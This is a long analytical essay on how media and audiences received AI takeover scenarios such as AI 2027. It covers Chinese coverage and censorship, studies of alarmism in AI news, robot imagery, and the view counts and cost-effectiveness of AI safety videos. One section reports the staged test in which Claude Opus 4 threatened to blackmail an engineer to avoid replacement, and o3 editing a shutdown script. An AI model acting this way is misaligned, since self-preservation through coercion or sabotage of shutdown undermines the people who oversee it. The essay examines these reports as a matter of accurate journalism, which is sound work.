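*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), a later and larger study, found a much bigger audience. It collected 61 mainland sources on four Western essays about advanced AI, one of them AI 2027. Duff, a British diplomat who did the work on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found more than 20 articles on AI 2027 and estimated their total readership at probably over a million. Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and twenty articles averaging 50,000 would reach a million. The piece whose readership the first study could not establish came from New Intelligence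 Era, which Duff calls AI Era. It has millions of followers and is one of the biggest AI accounts on WeChat.

Duff counted nearly 200,000 views for Zhihu threads about AI 2027. If his count includes the thread from April 2025, more than three quarters of those views had come by the time of the first study, within a few days in April. Most of the articles appeared after those few days.

A million views is equivalent to less than 0.1% of China's population, and a view doesn't show that someone read the text. Duff has weaker evidence for describing the coverage as overwhelmingly serious and sympathetic, since he relies on the fact that 85% of the sources took no position on the essays. Summarising an argument without comment shows that an outlet found it newsworthy, but not that anyone there agreed with it.

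### Who left China out

Five of the nine early pieces mention the competition between the United States and China, and four omit it. Duff found a similar share, 60%, in his larger set of AI 2027 articles, but he adds that most sources mention it only in passing.

Self-censorship is the most likely cause, according to jeanne_ and eeeee, who suppose that writers avoided anything that might get their accounts deleted. They also consider an editor's request, a publisher's rules and an order from the authorities. They could not tell which it was because they had only the published texts, and each of these causes would leave the same gap in a timeline. An early draft or a candid editor would show which cause applied to a particular article.

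New Intelligence Era published its article on WeChat before Sina Finance and The Paper carried it, and Duff attributes the timeline that omits China to New Intelligence Era itself. Someone there probably removed China, and the two larger sites carried an article that was already safe to print. That person may still have been following a rule or guessing what The Paper would accept.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors mostly made these choices, since the original essays are freely available in China and some outlets write openly about the rivalry. This is good evidence against a blanket ban, but it doesn't rule out an instruction to news sites alone, which would have left bloggers and Zhihu users free to write as they did. He also suggests that editors expected readers to care more about technology than about geopolitics.

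Censorship does not explain every omission. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wrote a column about AI 2027 in April 2025 for *Business Weekly Taiwan*, which is beyond the reach of mainland censors. Tang warned of governments and companies that "race ahead solely to outpace competitors", but left out DeepCent, the spies and the race with China, and mentioned China only as the target of American chip controls. A short column has to leave out most of the plot. One reader of the first study suggested analyzing American media the same way, and without that comparison it is hard to say how unusual the Chinese omissions are.

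However, lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission from the "doomsday timeline", because the article was long and already listed eight milestones. It is an even poorer explanation for the coverage of "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as an existential threat. Duff found that Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation without the paragraph about the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Only 18% of the sources on that essay mentioned competition between the US and China, compared with 60% of those on AI 2027. Direct criticism of the Party seems to have been harder to publish than a story in which China is a rival.

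National pride may matter as well. According to China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, the Chinese government treats AI as a source of pride and a field of international competition, so a story in which China gets its best model by theft and still loses is awkward for a Chinese editor. The story may also annoy readers. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the first study thought Chinese readers would see the theft as more "China bad" noise and be put off the rest.

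Chinese officials suppress some bad news about AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes censored posts about self-driving car crashes, and suggests that officials who promote AI as an economic engine may be silencing pessimists. New Intelligence Era, however, kept the pessimism when it made its cuts. Its article had "doomsday" in the headline and reported Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Its editors did not seem worried about dampening public optimism, although Asterisk, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful.

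### Censorship as a clue to policy

The AI 2027 website was accessible in China without a VPN. This surprised jeanne_ and eeeee, who suggested that censorship could indicate how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If China's leaders came to see AGI as an urgent national security issue, the two writers would expect the government to block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and give an official account of China's ambitions. If AI 2027 stayed available, that might mean AGI was not yet a priority.

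However, a site can stay unblocked for other reasons. The pair suggested that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and that AI 2027 had drawn too little engagement to concern them. Commenters pointed out that the firewall works from a blacklist, that even popular new sites can take months to be added, and that the censors may not have noticed this one. Another commenter thought that capable censors would distinguish predicting a disaster from advocating one, and might want Chinese officials to read the warning.

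The site was still freely accessible in China when Duff wrote in May 2026, thirteen months after publication. By then, it was less convincing that censors hadn't blocked it because they were slow to update the blacklist, or because few people were interested, since Duff estimated it had a million readers. But most of those readers probably saw a Chinese summary, often without the politically awkward parts, and the English original may have remained obscure enough for censors to ignore. Continued access could therefore mean that the government doesn't care about AGI, or that it cares a great deal and plans in private.

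By 2026 Chinese outlets were quick to report Western warnings about AI. New Intelligence Era summarised Amodei's essay a day after it appeared, and called him "gentle and elegant" despite his support for export controls on chips. In April, several sites carried a commentary on a panel about existential risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders held with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Duff's article came out in May, too early to include any Chinese response to the wave of coverage that September.

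## Alarming headlines, robot pictures and the language of danger

Critics often call coverage of AI takeover sensational without saying what would count as evidence. Readers can check an article against its original source for four signs of sensationalism. The writer may present as certain something the source described only as having some probability, say that a machine intended something when the source did not, leave out a condition of a test, or borrow an image or a name from a film. Kanchwala's promise in the *Free Press Journal* to show "exactly how it will happen" is an example of the first, and Douthat's mention of Skynet is an example of the last.

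A headline can use frightening words and still pass all four checks. "'Godfather of AI' says AI could kill humans", one of the alarming headlines that Columbia Journalism Review collected, passes because it names the source of the claim (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by his nickname) and keeps the word "could". Another headline quotes Microsoft's Bing chatbot as declaring "I want to be alive". It presents the chatbot's output as a wish and leaves out what the user had typed to get it.

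Researchers who study AI news in bulk mostly measure tone, subject or vocabulary. Their results show how common alarming language is, but not how often it is unjustified.

### What the content analyses counted

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. The study uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and analyses the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A program labelled these sentences with "semantic frames", which are types of situation with roles to fill. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" triggers the Warning frame, and the artists fill the role of speaker.

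The Warning frame's share of all frames tripled after the release, and the share of danger-related frames as a whole rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But readers saw more danger language mainly because there was more AI news. The sites went from publishing 132 articles a month to 842, and the number containing danger language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. That is more than a sevenfold rise, and it would have been more than sixfold even if the share of articles with danger language had stayed the same.

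Two annotators also read 400 sentences that contained danger-related frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%. Specific abuses such as fraud account for much of the increase. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28% by one count and 30.5% by the other, but the main results don't count takeover or extinction separately.

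Ryazanov and colleagues read the shift as a move towards alarmism. Another explanation is that more people were issuing warnings and reporters were accurately describing them. The data fit this explanation too, because the frames for statements and for leaders also became more common. Language that attributes intention to AI became relatively less common. Sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker increased from 190 to 1,011, but their share fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. This is a rough measure of personification, since it misses pronouns and human names and includes harmless phrases about what an AI "can learn".

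British headlines from early 2023 look more alarming. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 of them by theme and put 248, or 37%, under "Impending Danger". Another 26% explained the technology, and 13% described useful things it could do. The danger group includes a warning of "annihilation" from Elon Musk, but also "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", so readers cannot tell how many headlines were about extinction. Tabloids did not consistently run a larger share of danger headlines. The share was 50% in the *Daily Star*, 47% in the *Times* and 29% in the *Daily Mail*, although the *Mail*'s figure is based on barely thirty headlines.

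*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much coverage concerns extinction or loss of control. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and sort the harms in them. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, a category that covers extinction, loss of control and misalignment. Societal risks such as job losses and deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations in 32.9%. Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of all 42,853 articles.

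That figure could be too high or too low. GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of human annotators, and Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that humans had marked. They also lost about three quarters of their candidate articles to paywalls and dead links.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from six countries. Their category for AI safety, failures and limitations appeared in 20% of the American articles, but it covers both extinction and chatbots with weak guardrails. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones tended to write about unreliable products. Using the 20% as a measure of takeover coverage would greatly overstate it.

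The studies also appear to disagree about how an outlet's politics relates to its coverage of AI. Roe and Perkins found little difference between left- and right-leaning newspapers in Britain. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found liberal-leaning outlets more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried that it would magnify social biases. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. The last two results are compatible, because an outlet can be hostile to AI over social biases and still write little about extinction.

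Many people in the technology industry complain in private that news coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this belief, which they named the "Terminator Syndrome", in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's sentiment tool, which scores how positive or negative a text is, and found no support for the claim that AI coverage was negative. Most earlier studies in Ryazanov and colleagues' review found that coverage was positive overall, though some found it becoming slightly more negative over time.

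Most of the apparent conflict with the later studies comes from differences in dates and measures. The news articles Garvey and Maskal studied end four years before ChatGPT. Sentiment scores are also a poor test for sensationalism, because a headline promising that AI will cure cancer next year would score as positive. And if only about 3% of articles concern existential risk, even very grim ones would hardly move the average. Ryazanov and colleagues add that commercial sentiment tools often don't show why a text got its score.

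Reviews of the field also report mixed findings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites one study in which news stressed AI's benefits and another, by Sanguinetti and Palomo, in which coverage often showed AI as opaque and beyond human control. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a global study in which most AI headlines were neutral and the rest were more often negative than positive. Horvathova, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, observed that researchers had studied media coverage of AI in general but had not looked closely at coverage of existential risk.

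| Study | Material | Period | How it treats takeover or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garvey and Maskal | News texts | 1956–2018 | Measures overall tone only |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 news sites | May 2022 – May 2023 | Mixed with other broad threats |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | January – May 2023 | Mixed with job losses and other dangers |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harm | January 2022 – October 2024 | Separate category, with misalignment |
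| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting harm | January 2022 – October 2024 | Mixed with ordinary product failures |

### Robots in the pictures

Writers often don't choose the pictures for their articles. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher explains that newsroom visuals come from "quite a separate department". The usual images of AI go back to computer graphics of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which became more lifelike without anyone rethinking what they showed. A careful report on a language model can therefore appear under a picture of a cyborg.

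Editors also have a practical problem, because software is hard to photograph. A robot has a face, and readers can see at a glance that the story is about AI. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, called Arnold Schwarzenegger's red-eyed cyborg from *The Terminator* a "seductive image, particularly for the media".

Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit project that makes and collects alternatives, objects that such pictures suggest robots where there are none and hide the people who build the technology. It also thinks they may spread fear and distract from harms that AI already causes. The project's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) lists the clichés: humanlike robots, glowing brains, the Terminator, Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand, and the overuse of blue. The guide draws on a year of roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media,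 education, policy and the arts.

A robot picture is especially misleading next to a takeover scenario because it can lead readers to expect an armed cyborg. TRT World reasoned that machines would "surely need a physical form" to destroy humanity. In *AI 2027*, though, the AI has already won by the time drones hunt the last survivors.

Robots may also be less common in the press than the complaints suggest. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 images from six German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release. Human figures dominated, and the pictures generally suited the articles. An earlier study by Kong, which the paper cites, found people in 72% of the AI images in the *New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, found that robots were the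 most common type of image in articles from the website AITopics, but Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues point out that Zhai's team didn't list all the outlets behind those articles. Well-staffed newspapers seem to avoid the robot cliché more often than critics assume, but these studies provide little evidence about tabloids or small websites.

Scary pictures had little measurable effect on their own in the one experiment that tested them directly. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Participants saw either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots, or the film villains Skynet, the Terminator and Ultron. They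 then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 to 4.

The choice of picture made no significant difference by itself, but it made a small one in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning beside the film villains. These groups saw different words as well as different pictures, so the Terminator alone does not explain the gap of about half a point. Bingaman and colleagues also measured the response to a single brief exposure, and they asked about support for AI, not how likely people think a takeover is.

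### The model that "tried to blackmail" an engineer

In May 2025, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail to save itself. Two of the headlines sound like the start of a machine rebellion: TechCrunch's "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline" and the BBC's "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed".

Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published with the model, describes a staged test. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept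 being replaced. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as sharing its values. Anthropic added that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The headlines are misleading because they leave out the test conditions. The word "blackmail" is fair, since Anthropic used it too, and so is "resorts to" for something that happened in 84% of runs. But TechCrunch's readers could easily think that real engineers had tried to switch the model off and received threats, when the engineer and his affair were both invented. The BBC's "if told it will be removed" mentions one condition but not the model's lack of alternatives. The headline "AI model chose blackmail in most runs of a staged safety test" would have been about as long.

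The Week did better, telling readers that the emails were fictitious, although it left out the restricted choices. It was less careful with OpenAI's o3 model, quoting a line from the *Wall Street Journal* that o3 "rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down". In that test, run by the non-profit Palisade Research, o3 edited a separate script that was meant to shut it down and left its own program unchanged. The difference matters because a system that can rewrite itself would be much closer to the machines in a takeover scenario than one that can edit a file.

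A staged test can reveal a real danger even if the situation is unrealistic, as car crash tests do. Someone worried by the blackmail result can argue that safety training should have stopped the model from making the threat, however contrived the situation. A sceptic can answer that the model merely continued a story the researchers had begun by giving it a motive, a secret and no other way out. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how often models make such threats when they have other options, and whether models do so outside tests. People who read only the headlines could not have this argument, because they didn't know the researchers had staged the situation.

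### When restrained wording misleads

Mild language can distort a warning as badly as exaggeration does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. The headline "AI will kill everyone" leaves out the probability, and "Expert raises concerns about long-term AI safety" leaves out the deaths. Readers couldn't work out the forecast from either one. "One in ten chance that AI kills everyone, forecaster warns" is accurate and still very alarming. Ryazanov's program would probably label it as danger language, and it would have fitted easily under "Impending Danger" if a British newspaper had run it in 2023.

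Whether a headline seems sensational depends partly on how large the reader thinks the risk is. Roe and Perkins criticise headlines that make annihilation seem "just around the corner", because they don't think destruction is imminent. A reader who thinks catastrophe is much more likely might find the same headlines reasonable. They could all still agree on whether a journalist had quoted Musk correctly or left out a test condition, and checking such details is more useful than complaining about tone in general.

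People can reject the film version and still take the danger seriously. According to TRT World, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought the Terminator was unlikely to become real in the coming decades, "if ever at all". It still described giving machines power over life and death as an existential risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, journalists could write an alarming headline without exaggerating.

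This defence applies to plain words for grave outcomes, but not to vague comparisons with other catastrophes. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Such a comparison is informative if the journalist explains what the two have in common, such as the number of people at risk or the need for a treaty. Without that explanation, it mostly makes readers fear AI because they already fear the other subject.

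Strong language can also be precise. TRT World reported that scientists had altered a drug-discovery AI to look for harmful molecules, which then came up with 40,000 potentially poisonous ones in under six hours. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson could imagine someone using AI to spread a poison like anthrax faster, but she did not think this would threaten humanity's existence, and called it "just a horrible, awful weapon."

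## How many people read and watch takeover scenarios

The best audience figures for AI takeover scenarios come from videos, along with a few numbers that the AI 2027 team released about its website. Newspapers rarely disclose how many people open a particular article, but YouTube shows a view count on almost every video, and some producers also publish their watch times and costs.

A few weeks after publishing *AI 2027*, the team wrote in a post on reactions to it that almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched the interview with Patel. The team's page on the funding site Manifund, *AI Futures Project*, lists about a million "unique" visitors. Such counts usually track browsers, so someone who opens the site on both a phone and a laptop may be counted twice.

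Many of these visitors can't have read much. The average visit in October 2025 lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds, according to estimates by Similarweb (2025), a company that measures web traffic. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 700 words of the 71-page document in that time. The average may combine a few people who stayed for an hour with many who left at once, and readers in the first weeks may have stayed longer. Similarweb ranked the AI 2027 site between those of 80,000 Hours, which had 988,000 visits that month, and the research institute Epoch AI, which had 410,000. If the ranking roughly follows visits, AI 2027 still had several hundred thousand that month, half a year after it came out.

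### One video with ten million views

*We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video that 80,000 Hours made for its new YouTube channel, AI in Context, has the largest known audience of any retelling of AI 2027. It takes viewers through the scenario and ends with steps they can take themselves. The video came out on 9 July 2025, and its makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. A commenter on the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, soon reported 800,000 views.

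Messinger (2025), who works on the video programme, reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* that the total had reached 8.9 million by late December 2025. The post dates the count to "Dec 2024", which must be a slip for 2025 because the video came out seven months after that date. Messinger warns that language models drafted parts of the post and that some mistakes might remain. On 10 March 2026, Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that the count had recently passed 10 million.

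Messinger said in December that views had "very much tailed off". Average daily views fell from about 53,000 before the retrospective to roughly 14,000 afterwards, which is still close to the low end of the total the team had expected the video to get in its lifetime.

Other takeover videos have also found large audiences. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, released "What You Would See During an AI Takeover" on 19 October 2025. *What You Would See During an AI Takeover* (2025), an American Conservative University podcast episode, listed the video at 2,376,220 views on 2 December. Spartz had also made a video about AI 2027 with several million views, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*. Messinger calls the BBC film an "outlier success" for the BBC but gives no figure. BBC World Service wrote in its film's description on 1 August 2025 that the scenario had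 already "spurred many viral videos".

Most pieces on AI risk have much smaller audiences than these. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the British campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. A video that it paid another YouTube channel to make with it got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

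The Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco training programme for people who make videos and posts about AI safety, had similarly uneven results. Its first 11 fellows produced more than 260 pieces in eight weeks in early 2026 and reached an estimated 7 million views, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. That is about 27,000 views per piece, and fewer in total than the one video by 80,000 Hours. The video had been online for eight months by then, which gives it some advantage in the comparison. A few of the fellows' pieces may also have had far more views than the average.

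The average is a poor guide to how many views a typical piece gets, because a few pieces get most of the views. Adding up the totals can also count the same people more than once, since they watch several of these videos. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, describes hearing Patel's interview, reading AI 2027, and then watching both Spartz's video and the one by 80,000 Hours. Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, believes that people who watch such channels tend to subscribe to all of them. The figures for English-language videos and Duff's estimate of the Chinese readership are both counts of views, and nobody has worked out how many separate people they represent.

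### Why the team thinks it worked

The video took about nine weeks to make, including three days of filming. It required 450 hours of staff time and about $50,000 in direct costs, for a total cost of about $160,000. Messinger thinks it succeeded partly because it tells a story, so viewers want to know what happens next, and partly because it looks like a film. Its producer, Phoebe Brooks, came from film, and its presenter, Floyd, is a former actor. The cinematic look owed something to luck, since the team had been aiming for something closer to an ordinary explainer.

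The team also kept changing the title and the thumbnail. YouTube lets a channel show different thumbnails to different people and compare the results. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of versions for every video, most of them after launch, and testing them for about six hours at a time. Results often changed between the third hour and the sixth. The team found it hard to predict the winners, though large text did well and graphs did surprisingly well. It once tested thumbnails with paid advertisements before a launch, but the results did not match those after the launch.

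80,000 Hours could also announce the video to a newsletter with over 500,000 subscribers (80,000 Hours, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*), which was an unusual start for a brand-new channel. But the newsletter can't account for most of the 8.9 million views, and the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube offered it rose over time. Messinger infers that the strangers YouTube showed it to liked the look of it more than the first viewers did, many of whom had come from the newsletter.

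It's hard to know which of these reasons mattered most, but the channel's next video offers a comparison. "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one" is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". It had the same presenter and a similar style, and it cost slightly more, at about $174,000. By December 2025 it had 2.7 million views, less than a third of the first video's total, although it had been out for three months less. People who saw its thumbnail were more likely to click, and those who clicked watched a larger share of the video (35% on average, against 29%). Good production may well have helped both videos, but it doesn't explain the gap in views.

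Messinger guesses that people shared the AI 2027 video more. About 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the Grok video. That would be about 360,000 views against 30,000, which explains only a small part of the 6.2 million gap between the two videos. Sharing may still have mattered early on, if it led YouTube to recommend the video. Messinger also suggests that the Grok video had a weaker emotional climax and that a new channel's second video is less exciting than its first.

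The subject itself probably helped a great deal, since several very different channels did unusually well with AI 2027. Besides the BBC and Spartz, the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan made a video about it that got 8.1 times her average views. This comparison is informative because her average already reflects her presenting style and existing audience. However, these examples are all successes, so they may overstate how reliably the subject attracts viewers. 7okis's walkthrough of the same scenario on Bilibili got almost no viewers.

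### How viewers responded

The average view of the 80,000 Hours video lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of its length. Messinger gives a benchmark of 40–50% for a solid long video, but this figure came from the AI model Claude, and Messinger thought it seemed far too high. A commenter pointed out that longer videos usually lose more of their viewers, so minutes are a fairer measure than percentages.

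If the average view covers 29% of the video, at most about a third of views can have reached its last tenth, unless people skipped ahead. Most viewers therefore probably never saw the advice on what to do, which comes at the end, or any caveat that came late.

Of the viewers who rated the video, 97.3% liked it. Its 363,413 likes equaled about 4% of views, and it brought the channel about 197,000 new subscribers. It had 35,000 comments, or 0.4% of views, a rate Messinger found surprisingly low. The number of comments was still large compared with another YouTuber's page-by-page recap of the scenario, which had 575 when the AI 2027 team tried to read some of them in spring 2025.

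The most common complaints were that the video was too speculative, that it was alarmist, and that it framed the future as a contest between the United States and China. Some commenters thought it overestimated AI, because they saw language models as mere "prediction tools" that could never reach superintelligence. In a separate review, Matt Reardon objected mainly that the video didn't make an argument. Viewers can follow and enjoy a story without learning why its writers think each step is likely.

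Another critic, commenting on the retrospective, thought the video should have begun with three caveats that it left out. AI 2027 depends heavily on its authors' judgement, so viewers who don't share or trust that judgement have little reason to accept its conclusions. Some critics argue that the timelines model gives much the same answer whatever data goes into it. The forecast also relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle, which have themselves been criticised.

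The first caveat is fair, and the team says much the same on its own site. The team has also conceded part of the second. In its post on reactions to *AI 2027*, it admitted that it had added an accelerating trend to one of its models in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should make clearer how heavily the trend affects the results. It also said that its views rested more on a second model with less of this problem. The third caveat, that the forecast relies on a disputed measurement, justifies wider error bars but doesn't make the forecast worthless.

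The same commenter felt the video implied that most experts agree with the scenario, and countered with a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey is good evidence against an expert consensus, but it doesn't directly contradict AI 2027, in which AI systems reach superintelligence largely by inventing better methods. A one-minute discussion of this would have taken up about 3% of the video.

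### Viewer-minutes per dollar

View counts treat someone who leaves after ten seconds the same as someone who watches for half an hour. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a measure that counts time instead, and they used it to compare channels that make videos about AI safety. Its basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. They multiply the viewer-minutes by three judgements of quality and divide by the cost:

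(views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost in dollars

Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills. Fidelity is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialise in AI safety. Alignment is how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. A rater who thinks takeover scenarios do harm would give a faithful retelling a negative alignment score, so a larger audience would make the overall result worse.

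Without the quality scores, the 80,000 Hours video got 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, or about 11 cents per viewer-hour. This is its 1.4 million watch hours (84 million minutes), which already account for views, length and share watched, divided by $160,000. The same calculation gives about 145 viewer-minutes per dollar for the Grok video.

The cost is less certain than the watch time. Floyd had earlier told Abramovitch the total cost was $126,000, which would raise the result to 667. Nearly all of the difference is in staff time, which Floyd put at about $75,000 and Messinger at $110,000.

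Either result is far better than advertising would achieve. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that paying YouTube to promote a video buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement costs about the same per minute watched. Those figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement. However, anyone can buy viewing time at those rates, whereas 525 is the result for one exceptional hit. If the video had reached 50,000 views, the top of the team's expected range, with the same average watch time, it would have produced about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next video needs to know how often such hits happen, which can't be estimated from one success.

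### Disputes over the measure

Abramovitch and Chen used creators' viewing data where they had it, and otherwise assumed that people watched 33% of a video. Trazzi replied that this was far too high for podcasts. His most popular podcast episodes averaged about 12%, while a good 12-minute video of his reached about 40%. For Patel's three-hour interview on AI 2027, 33% would mean about an hour of watching per view, and 12% would mean about 22 minutes.

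| Piece | Audience | Minutes each | Viewer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 website, at October's average visit | 1,000,000 visitors | 2.75 | 2.8 million |
| Patel's interview, if viewers watched 12% | 166,000 views | 22 | 3.7 million |
| Patel's interview, if viewers watched 33% | 166,000 views | 61 | 10.1 million |
| 80,000 Hours video | 8.9 million views | 9.4 | 84 million |

The figures for the website and the interview cover just the first few weeks, and the interview's figures also exclude people who only listened to the audio. Even so, people seem to have spent many times longer in total watching the 80,000 Hours video than reading AI 2027. The interview had less than 2% as many views as the video, but between 4% and 12% as many viewer-minutes.

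Some of the estimates were badly wrong. Trazzi calculated that his TikTok clips had produced about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the first version of the ranking. Miles reported 46 million viewer-minutes for his channel, compared with an estimate of about 32 million, and said he had received only about $300,000 in funding, compared with an estimated cost of $1 million. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Miles also pointed out that the estimate seemed to omit his videos for another channel, Computerphile, which had more viewer-minutes than his own. Both creators had reason to object to estimates that made them look inefficient, but they supported their objections with viewing data.

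Trazzi also objected to counting views that a channel had paid for. He had seen podcasts with about 20,000 views and only 50 likes, or 0.25%, which suggested to him that most viewers had come from advertisements and hadn't much liked what they saw. If nearly all of a podcast's views are bought, he argued, its viewer-minutes per dollar mostly reflect the price of advertising. Abramovitch saw no problem, since the money spent on advertisements already counts as a cost. He is right about the arithmetic, but a minute that someone chose to watch is probably worth more than one that came from an advertisement. The 80,000 Hours video doesn't fit Trazzi's pattern, because its rate of likes was about 16 times higher.

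The quality scores were the most subjective part. Miles got 12 for audience quality, partly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Most of these people were at gatherings in San Francisco, and Abramovitch accepted that this biased the answers. Rational Animations, an animation channel, got 4. Trazzi thought the difference was too large, since Miles had started years earlier and so was the first name anyone would think of. Abramovitch encouraged readers to use their own scores, so two careful people can rank the same channels differently. He also suggested that an audience of only the US president might deserve a score of a billion. At that score, one minute of the president's attention would count about 12 times as much as all 84 million viewer-minutes of the 80,000 Hours video, assuming an average audience for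 the video.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, questioned whether every minute should count equally, since he suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came out far ahead. Abramovitch replied that nobody changes career because of a one-minute clip, and that people who act have usually spent a long time with a subject. Both could be right about different goals, since a short clip may be enough to tell people that takeover scenarios exist but can't explain why anyone believes one.

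### What the counts leave out

Trazzi argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He cited a video by the channel Siliconversations, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which urged viewers throughout to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. A film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced many fewer emails. At the Siliconversations video's rate, it would have produced about 35,000.

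Emails are easy to count, but using them as a measure favours videos that ask for something quick. Trazzi himself called a formula based on them "a bit short-sighted", since a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. The number of emails sent also doesn't show whether any representative read them or changed position.

YouTube's analytics show a channel how long people watched, but not whether they understood the video, changed their minds or behaved differently afterwards. A viewer who played the 80,000 Hours video to the end would add the same number of minutes to the total whether they were convinced by it, dismissed it or slept through it. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's work, Percy concluded that they had measured cost and watch time, and should not have called this effectiveness.

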